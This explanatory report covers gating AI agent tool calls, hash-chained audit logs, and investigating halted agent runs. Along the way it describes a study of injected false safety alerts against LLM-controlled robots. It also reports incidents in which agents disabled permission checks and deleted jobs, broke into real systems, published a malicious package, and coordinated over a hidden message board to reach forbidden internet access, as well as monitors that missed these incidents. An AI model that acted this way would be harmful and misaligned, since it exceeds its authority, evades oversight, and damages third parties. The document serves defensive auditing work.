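- **Keeping tool results away from the gate**, as Anthropic does with auto mode's classifier, removes the most direct route for planted text, but also some useful evidence.

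Attackers can also fake a warning instead of slowing the check. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, added short false safety alerts to the speech that four models received while controlling a simulated home robot. With the five most effective alerts and no defence, the models stopped the robot in 68% of trials on average. Several different alerts generally worked better than one repeated alert, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence of danger.

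The researchers tested six protective instructions against a baseline that trusted the audio. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced the average stop rate to 12%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Under this instruction, one model rarely stopped the robot but spent most of its turns acknowledging the alerts. The task still made little progress, though an operator who counted only full stops would have thought the defence had worked.

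Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defence has to be outside the model. They suggest verifying a speaker's voice before the words reach the model, or using hardware interlocks and separate safety classifiers, though they didn't test any of these. With voice verification, a bystander in danger could no longer stop the robot by shouting. A physical stop button would let them stop it, and an attacker would have to be in the room to misuse it.

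The harness can limit what each kind of alarm can stop. Any outsider can write a suspicious phrase in a customer ticket, so that phrase should hold up only that ticket while other refunds continue. An attempt by the agent to pay a stranger is better grounds for ending the run, because an attacker who can provoke it may already be steering the agent. Even if alarms hold only single tickets, an attacker can still run up review costs. If each held ticket costs 5 dollars to review, 200 forged tickets cost the shop 1,000 dollars, so the shop also needs to limit how many tickets one customer can submit.

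## How is the record of a halted run kept complete?

An audit trail is the stored record of what a run requested, what the gate decided and what the harness executed. After a halt, people most need the last entries, because they show which call failed and why the run ended. Those entries are also the most likely to be missing. For example, a database crash can both trigger the halt and erase the newest records, and the usual protection against tampering doesn't reveal the loss.

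### Events, hash chains and checkpoints

In Oathpost, the governance layer that Shaw tested, each decision produces an event. The event contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an operation id that matches the record to the request. Oathpost links all of a customer's events in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The hash of the i-th event, e_i, is:

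h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own event and every earlier one. The events also carry consecutive numbers. To verify the chain, a program recomputes each hash from the start and checks that no number is missing or repeated.

Anyone who controls the whole database could change an event and recompute every later hash. Oathpost therefore periodically signs a checkpoint, a single hash that summarises a range of events. If someone outside the system keeps a copy of the checkpoint, a rewritten chain will not match it.

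### A chain that has lost its newest entries

Suppose the refund run leaves three events:

- **e_1:** ALLOW, look up the order.
- **e_2:** ALLOW, refund 450 dollars.
- **e_3:** DENY, write to the ledger. The harness then ends the run.

| Damage to the chain | What verification finds |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes 450 to 45 in e_2 | h_2 is wrong |
| Somebody deletes e_2 | Number 2 is missing, and h_3 doesn't follow from h_1 |
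| The database loses e_3 | No error |
| The database loses e_2 and e_3 | No error |

Verification finds no error in the last two cases because no event refers to the events after it. A chain that has lost its third event is identical to one that only ever had two. If e_3 is missing, an auditor finds a refund with no ledger entry and may conclude that the agent failed to make one. If e_2 is missing too, the shop has paid 450 dollars and has no record of who or what authorised it.

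Losing the end of a chain is called truncation. The chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a system that filters what an AI assistant receives from a shared screen, accepts even an empty list. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim protection against truncation.

A checkpoint reveals truncation only if it covers the lost events. In the example, a checkpoint of all three events would reveal that e_3 was missing, but a checkpoint of only the first two would not. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred of the newest events had no checkpoint yet. At 30 requests per second, 300 events represent ten seconds of decisions.

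The robot gate in *AuthGuard-R* periodically signs its latest hash or anchors it by storing it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history can disappear unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. A harness could also anchor the latest hash whenever it halts a run. An anchor can show that events are missing, but it cannot restore them.

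### No decision without a record

Oathpost tries to prevent the loss by saving each decision before announcing it. Shaw calls this rule "no decision without a record". For each tool call, the decision service goes through seven steps:

1. It checks that it has the same version of the policy as its policy engine.
2. It reads counters, such as the number of recent calls, from a fast in-memory store called Redis.
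3. It works out what the call would affect and looks up the tool in the database.
4. Two separate programs evaluate the policy, and they must agree on the result of every rule.
5. It checks delegated permissions, approvals, budgets and any kill switch that an operator has set.
6. It adds the event to the hash chain and commits it to the database.
7. It builds the answer and sends it to the client library.

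If a step fails, the service normally replies that it is unavailable instead of giving a decision. For a role set to fail closed, the client library then blocks the call, so the refund cannot go ahead without a record of its approval. The only exception is step 2. If Redis is down, roles that don't both enforce the policy and fail closed still get a decision, and the event marks the affected rules as "not evaluated".

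The rule works only if the record survives a crash. Oathpost uses PostgreSQL, which by default confirms a commit after writing it to disk. With the faster asynchronous setting, PostgreSQL confirms commits before they reach the disk, and a crash in the next few hundred milliseconds can erase them. Its documentation warns against this setting for programs that rely on a commit to take outside actions, as a gate that approves payments does.

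Recording first can also cause more halts, because a call fails if the service cannot save its record. If the harness halts on the first failure, a 20-second database outage could end every run that requests a call during the outage. As with other gate outages, the harness can avoid most of these halts by waiting and asking again.

### Thirteen faults and 70 runs

Shaw sent Oathpost 30 requests per second for 75 seconds at a time. In most runs, a fault began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. The 13 faults included killing or freezing the database, slowing or cutting its network connection, filling its storage, and killing the decision service itself. Shaw did five runs for each fault and five without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

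Verification cannot detect truncation, so Shaw's test clients kept their own list of the answers they received. A checking program compared this list with the chain after each run.

The clients received 125,112 decisions. Each appeared in the chain exactly once, and the chain contained no unrequested decisions. The table shows what else happened under some of the faults.

| Condition, five runs each | Requests refused | Requests with no answer | Unanswered but recorded | Decisions over 2 seconds late |
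|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Record storage full | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision service killed three times per run | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| All 70 runs | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

("Late" means that the answer arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the client library would have given up.)

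Shaw then repeated the database crash with asynchronous commits. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification. The clients had received these decisions between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command to kill the database. If a harness had halted its runs because of the crash, the missing records would have been among the last before the halt. The loss averaged 1.4 decisions per crash at 30 requests per second, so a busier service would probably lose more.

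The absence of losses with durable commits is weaker evidence than the total of 125,112 decisions suggests, because the risk is concentrated around the moment of the fault and each fault had only five runs. Zero losses in five crashes is statistically compatible with a loss in up to 45% of such crashes. The mechanism is a better reason for confidence, because the service creates the answer only after the database has saved the record, and losses appeared in every run when Shaw removed the durable commit.

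The faults did produce the opposite mismatch. The chain held 287 decisions that never reached a client and 4,548 that arrived late. A fail-closed client would have blocked those calls, even where the chain records ALLOW. An investigator therefore can't conclude from an ALLOW entry alone that the call ran.

In a separate test of 17,810 calls through the client library, 364 calls from fail-closed roles were refused, and none of them ran. Fail-open roles continued during outages, and 103 of their calls ran without a recorded decision. Each of these left a gap marker, a note in a local journal that the call had run ungoverned. Another 65 calls had both a decision and a gap marker, because the library timed out just before the service recorded its decision. Counting governed and ungoverned calls separately would count those 65 twice.

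For one refused request, the database saved an ALLOW but crashed before confirming it, so the service told the client it was unavailable. Shaw concludes from the code that a retry could have added a second record of the same call to the chain, because the service releases the call's idempotency key after an error. Saving the key's result in the same transaction as the event would prevent the duplicate.

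### The cost of recording first

At 20 decisions per second, adding the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds that the server spent on an average decision, or 45%. The larger drawback is that it limits each customer's traffic. Oathpost has to add events to a customer's chain one at a time because every event needs the hash of the one before it. Each addition takes about 13 milliseconds, so a chain can accept roughly 77 events per second.

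In the full system, one customer sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions per second. That median is enough for nearly ten six-call refund runs every second, so a single shop would hardly notice the limit, but a company with thousands of busy agents might. Each customer has a separate chain, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

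Waiting for the disk takes about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Most of the rest is spent sending messages between the service and the database and preparing the event. With asynchronous commits, the sustained rate was 59.6 per second, and the difference from synchronous commits was well within measurement noise. On this machine, an operator who chose asynchronous commits would give up the guarantee for almost no gain in speed.

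Durability can slow other designs far more. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests per second when it buffered its records and about 242 when it saved each one to disk first. Beshane timed only the logging component, so disk writes made up a larger share of the work than they do in Oathpost.

Distance from the database matters more for Oathpost. Shaw estimates that an extra 3 milliseconds per exchange would roughly halve the limit. In tests with 50 milliseconds added in each direction, the service delivered only about one decision per second. Combining the database exchanges into one and letting several events share a single write to disk could raise the limit without weakening the rule, but Shaw hasn't measured either change.

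### Untested denials, dishonest operators and bypassed gates

The fault tests did not cover the record of a denial that stops a call, though such records explain many halted runs. All the rule-breaking requests in the tests came from a role in observe mode, for which the service records DENY but lets the call run. The result probably holds for enforced denials too, because the same code saves both kinds of decision before the service responds.

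All the tests ran on one laptop, with one fault at a time. Speeds would differ on other machines, but the record and the answer would still come in the same order. The tests killed the database program but didn't cut the power, and a power cut can destroy data that a disk has reported as saved. Shaw built both Oathpost and the program that checked it.

Shaw assumes an honest operator. A dishonest one could delete the newest events before a checkpoint covers them, and recording first doesn't prevent that. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another authorisation system for agents, lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. Without that copy, a user with full access to the database could rewrite the whole chain unnoticed.

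The tests also assume that every call passes through the gate. If an agent pays a customer another way, the payment produces no event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that anchors its records on a blockchain, but it explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signing cannot reveal a forbidden action that a party leaves out of the log it submits. The omission changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoints, so everything still verifies. The paper cites an experiment with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

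For the refund agent, the payment service already keeps such an outside log. The shop could compare the service's list of payments with the chain every night and investigate any refund that has no recorded ALLOW. The comparison would catch truncation, deletion and bypassed gates, but only for actions that the payment service records. It would miss a lost denial, because a call that never ran produces no payment.

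### Logging that fails open

Many systems make the opposite choice and let the agent continue when the log fails. Shaw describes several:

- **NovaFabric**, which records agent runs for replay and audit, drops events under a stated policy if it cannot reach its collector. Its designers require that recording never stall the agent or make it fail.
- **A gateway for language-model traffic** also lets requests through when its logging fails. Its developers report that their first asynchronous audit queue silently lost data in production.
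- **Open Policy Agent**, the policy engine that Oathpost uses, keeps its own decision logs in memory before uploading them and discards the oldest when the memory is full.
- **An authorisation layer by Uchibeke** fails closed on the decision but writes the record after returning it, so a crash between the two can leave an approved action without evidence.

Failing open makes sense for a log that developers use to find bugs, since losing a few events does less harm than stopping everybody's work. It is harder to defend when the log is the only evidence that somebody authorised a payment. An attacker who can overload the log could also use the resulting gap to hide an action.

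The choice can differ by tool. Tracekit, another system in Shaw's review, blocks some classes of tool while the service that signs its records is unreachable. It lets other classes run and adds a signed record of the gap later.

A system that fails open can still record the gap so that an auditor knows where to look. Oathpost's client library writes its gap marker to disk before the call proceeds. In Shaw's tests, writing a comparable line to a local file took about 0.09 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time needed to extend the hash chain. A local note lacks the chain's protection against tampering, and Shaw didn't test whether the journal survives a client crash.

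### Laws and standards

The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period for both.

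These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

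None of the three articles specifies whether a system must stop when it cannot write its log. An operator could meet the six-month rule and still lose the last events before every crash.

Keeping logs for months can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, because removing an event breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content in its log and computes the chain's hashes from fingerprints of that content. It can then erase the content while keeping a record of each decision and its outcome, and the chain can still be verified.

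NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems in general, covers logging failures in control AU-5. When logging fails, the control requires an organisation to alert designated people within a set time and take any further actions it has chosen in advance. These may include shutting the system down or overwriting the oldest records, or the organisation may decide that the alert is enough.

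Two optional additions to AU-5 are closer to Oathpost's rule. AU-5(4) calls for a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, after logging failures that the organisation specifies, unless another way of logging is available. AU-5(5) calls for that alternative way of logging. For the refund agent, a reduced mode could mean reading tickets but issuing no refunds. Another addition, AU-5(1), requires a warning before log storage fills up. This would help an operator of Oathpost, which refused every request once its record storage was full.

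Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, go further and put the record before the action. They are individual proposals, and none is an adopted standard. IETF's *Agent Audit Trail* defines a hash-chained log format for agents. According to Shaw, it requires a record before execution for denied and high-risk actions, and its latest revision adds signed statements of completeness. (The draft's abstract dates the AI Act's logging duty to August 2026, which the amendment has overtaken.)

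Dembowski (2026), in *AgentLedger PoB*, proposes that the gate write a signed "denied" receipt to the chain before anyone attempts the action, as proof that the gate ran and rejected it. Another draft in Shaw's review requires the system to save a record of an approval's use before it releases an ALLOW, so that a crash cannot make the same approval valid twice. A fourth draft, by contrast, recommends that hooks that only observe an agent generally fail open.

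Limiting the requirement to denied and high-risk actions also lets the pipeline handle more calls. If one call in ten needed a durable record first, a chain that accepts 58.5 records per second could support about 585 calls per second, if the rest of the system kept up. The operator would have weaker evidence about the other nine calls, which would mostly be reads for the refund agent.

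## What can an investigator learn from the record, and what does it leave out?

An investigator can work out from a complete log what the agent requested, what the gate decided and why the run ended. Answering other questions requires evidence from outside the log, and the log of a halted run can't show what the agent would have done next.

### The log of the halted refund run

Suppose the shop's gate and harness write to the same log, and the harness halts the refund run when the gate denies the ledger entry. The log entries below are invented but modelled on Oathpost's events. A1 to A5 are the operation ids.

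| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Run 318 starts. Role: refund agent. Policy version: 12 |
| 2 | 14:02:07 | A1, read ticket 5518: ALLOW |
| 3 | 14:02:08 | A1 succeeded |
| 4 | 14:02:10 | A2, find order 2290: ALLOW |
| 5 | 14:02:11 | A2 succeeded |
| 6 | 14:02:13 | A3, check refund eligibility of order 2290: ALLOW |
| 7 | 14:02:14 | A3 succeeded. Eligible for 450 dollars |
| 8 | 14:02:16 | A4, refund 450 dollars to the customer's card: ALLOW. All rules passed |
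| 9 | 14:02:18 | A4 succeeded. Payment receipt R77 |
| 10 | 14:02:21 | A5, write 450 dollars to the ledger for R77: DENY. Rule "ledger writers" failed: role not on the list |
| 11 | 14:02:21 | Run 318 halted. Cause: denial of A5 |
| 12 | 14:02:22 | Alert sent to the accounts team |

Line 10 identifies the request that ended the run and the rule that blocked it. Because a fixed rule blocked the request, rather than a person or a classifier, the investigator can look up version 12 of the policy and find out who wrote the rule.

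Lines 3, 5, 7 and 9 show that three reads and one payment had already taken place. The investigator can infer that the customer has the money and the ledger has no entry. The customer also never received an email, but the agent hadn't requested it yet, so the log has no line about it and only someone who knows the shop's procedure would notice it was missing. An employee may have corrected the ledger since 14:02, so the investigator should check the ledger itself.

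Line 12 shows that the harness sent an alert, but not that anybody read it. The log should also record who acknowledged the alert and what they did. In OpenAI's 20 September incident, the run continued for hours after a person had acknowledged the alert.

### A recorded decision is not an executed action

Oathpost's chain would contain only the decisions (lines 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10). Without line 9, the investigator would know that the gate permitted the refund but not whether the customer received it. The ALLOW may have reached the client too late, as in some of Shaw's fault tests, so the investigator should check the payment service's records.

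A recorded DENY can also mislead, because in observe mode the call runs anyway. Oathpost records this only in a second field, the "effective decision", which then contains ALLOW. An investigator who reads only the first field would conclude that the ledger entry was never made.

Sometimes the chain has no entry for the call that ended the run. Each of Oathpost's decision processes admits at most 64 requests at once and immediately refuses any further request without recording it. A fail-closed client then blocks the call. If the harness halts the run for this reason, the last entry in the chain is the ALLOW for the previous call, so the harness needs its own record of why it stopped.

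When the records disagree, the investigator can look for the first point where the work departs from the recorded decision, using the same comparison that Deng and colleagues used to distinguish model faults from harness faults.

### Actions and flags that leave no record

An agent that bypasses the gate may leave only the damage as evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes how an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

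An empty list of flags can be just as uninformative. The Next Web's commentary *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap during which one setting disabled both the filters and the log of their flags. A reviewer at the time could have mistaken the empty log for evidence that nothing suspicious had happened. Anthropic still had stored conversations and later ran a new classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 conversations outside the company's own security tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

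### A denial without a reason

If line 10 contained only "A5: DENY", there would be three possible explanations. The role might rightly lack permission to write to the ledger, somebody might have forgotten to add the role to the list, or the gate might have failed closed because it couldn't load the list. The log would be identical in all three cases.

Other runs can help distinguish these explanations. If every refund run since Tuesday has stopped at the ledger and none did before, somebody probably changed the policy or broke the gate on Tuesday. The investigator could also submit a harmless test entry from an account known to have permission. If the gate denies that too, the fault is probably in the gate. These checks take time, and most would be unnecessary if the log recorded the rule name and policy version.

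### What would have happened without the halt

Even with the reason on record, the investigator can't tell from this log whether the halt prevented harm. If the agent had continued, it might have reported the missing permission and emailed the customer, or it might have tried to write the entry through somebody else's account.

This gap biases estimates of how often a gate is wrong. Damage may reveal that the gate allowed a dangerous call, but a harmless call that was denied never runs, so that mistake comes to light only if somebody complains or checks.

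In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, the gate denied 83 dangerous calls and about 400 harmless ones. Suppose users complain about a quarter of the wrongful denials, and the operator counts all other denials as correct. The operator will find 100 false alarms, a rate of 0.1% instead of 0.4%, and conclude that 79% of denials were correct when the true figure is 17%. The bias is probably worse in unattended runs because nobody is there to complain. An operator who instead counts every denial as wrong unless they find an attack will underestimate how many were correct, because stopping an attack early also removes much of the evidence for it.

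Reviewing a random sample of denials corrects much of this bias. If reviewers checked 100 of the 483 denials and judged each one correctly, they would find about 17 dangerous calls, give or take seven. But reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

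Replaying the run shows more directly what might have happened if the agent had not halted. The shop could restore a copy of its data, replace the payment service with a simulated one, and let the agent continue past the denial. It should do this several times, because the same model can act differently from the same starting point.

Anthropic used this method to study incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One, an internal research model, eventually realised that its target was real and stopped.

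When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original log had made it look more careful than it was. The researchers also changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when added clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour until the evidence showed unambiguously that it was on the real internet.

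A replay can't fully replace the missing outcome, because the model may recognise that it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. A small number of replays also leaves the rate of harm uncertain. If 20 replays of the refund run all ended harmlessly, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

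### Short logs of halted runs and long logs of continued ones

The refund log has 12 lines, and an investigator can find the trigger within a minute. If the harness had used deny-and-continue, the log might have gone on like this:

- **A6**, write the ledger entry with an employee's login: DENY.
- **A7**, file a correction request with the accounts team: ALLOW.
- **A8**, email the customer: ALLOW.

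In A6, the agent tried to get around the rule, which would be a reason to examine the agent closely. In A7, it then found a permitted way to report the problem. The halted log includes neither action, so its 12 lines could be the same whether the agent was careful or reckless.

The logs of Anthropic's incidents, from runs lasting between about 10 and 34 hours, show how much an agent's later steps can reveal. Mythos 5 was trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to buy a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked and uploaded the package. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.

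Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In the Mythos 5 incident, this would have protected the 15 systems, but the log would have ended before most of the behaviour that worried Anthropic and before the research model stopped on its own. Developers can study this behaviour without putting anyone's systems at risk by letting agents continue in a properly sealed sandbox.

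Longer logs often include the agent's explanations, which an investigator should not treat as fact. Anthropic initially concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had repeatedly said. It later regretted basing such a strong claim on their statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 received the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

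### Finding the step that caused a failure

The call that triggers a halt is easy to find, but the mistake behind it may have happened much earlier. An agent might misread a ticket at step 1 and receive its first denial at step 5. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution".

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this. It has 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the agent and the step responsible. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original paper reported finding the right step in only 25.5% of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

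Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the responsible step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so an investigator who relied on it would often have the right agent but the wrong step. Those cases involve 5.7 agents on average, and a random guess would find the right agent about 18% of the time.

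GPT-4o is an old model, and logs from a single agent are now much easier to analyse. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 logs from a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, and leaves out the single-agent ones because systems already attribute those failures almost perfectly. A current model would therefore probably be useful to someone investigating the refund agent, but failures in teams of agents remain harder to trace.

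Even a high score should be compared with a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that the position of the labelled step can distort results, so it measures the gain over a method that guesses from position alone. In a collection of halted runs, a tool that always chose the last call would identify every trigger without diagnosing anything.

It can also be unclear when a failure became inevitable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines a failure as inevitable at a given step if every feasible continuation fails. In the refund run, that depends on which continuations count as feasible. If nobody could have changed the agent's permissions, the failure was inevitable before step 1. If an employee could have granted the permission at 14:03, the halt made the failure inevitable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)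 addresses this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 cases that accepts several expert opinions about each failure and records the experts' reasons.

### Summaries that lose the word "unverified"

People often read a summary of a log instead of the log itself, and a summary can present an unverified claim as fact. Suppose the refund ticket contains the sentence "Your manager has approved this", and the log marks it as the customer's unverified claim. If the summary says "refund approved by manager", the investigator may never ask whether the manager did.

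*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how this loss affects language models that decide whether an action may go ahead. The test used 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. One version of the accompanying note attributed the authorisation to another agent and marked it as unverified, while the other stated only that the action was authorised.

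| Model making the decision | Risky actions approved, marked "unverified" | Risky actions approved, mark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

The mark can disappear without anyone removing it on purpose. When Hu asked models to summarise such notes, they dropped the unverified status entirely in 10% to 13% of outputs. Models that compressed the notes for storage in an agent's memory dropped it in 36% to 90% of outputs. In a full pipeline with a summariser, a memory and a final decision, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on which model made the decision.

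The lost mark explains only part of that increase. With a better summariser, the wording about verification survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the models still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The models' caution was also crude when the mark was intact. In the pipeline test, Qwen2.5-14B refused every harmless request as well as every risky one. Most of the models were small. Hu also tested automated approval rather than people investigating a past run, so the percentages don't carry over to human investigators.

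Telling the deciding model to reject unverified claims didn't reliably help, because some models ignored the instruction and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data. In the refund log, a separate field could hold the claim's source and status, and a program could copy that field unchanged into every summary. Each sentence of the summary could also link to the log lines behind it, so an investigator can check the original wording.

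### Logs that went unread for months

The transcripts of Anthropic's security tests contained clear evidence of the break-ins, but nobody noticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents in its July report dates from April 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and by the next day had found all three cases among 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

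Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent that searched for the relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Anthropic found the incident in August and then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity. A later review can therefore recover a lot from stored logs, provided it covers all of them.

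Automated monitors can also misinterpret a log. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

People at OpenAI noticed warning signs but didn't stop the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in tests used a shared software service as a message board and gained forbidden internet access. An internal team observed both in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same message board, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know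 about the message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the following week, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to that attack until 20 July.

The UK AI Security Institute responded faster to an incident in its own tests. The Record reports that the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor on 28 July. The institute contained the incident within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. Because the alarm came from network traffic, the institute didn't have to find the problem in the transcripts first.

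*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the listed incidents if operators applied it. However, an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on such a list.

Reviewers cannot read everything by hand at this scale. According to the August risk report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, researchers manually review about 50 runs a week, which automated monitors and a summarisation tool select. The monitors examine a quarter of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. If each call has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the chance of sampling at least one call is 63% for a 500-call run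 but only about 1% for a six-call refund run. Halted runs are often short, so an operator who samples calls at random will rarely see one. It is safer to send every halt to a reviewer and sample only the runs that finished.
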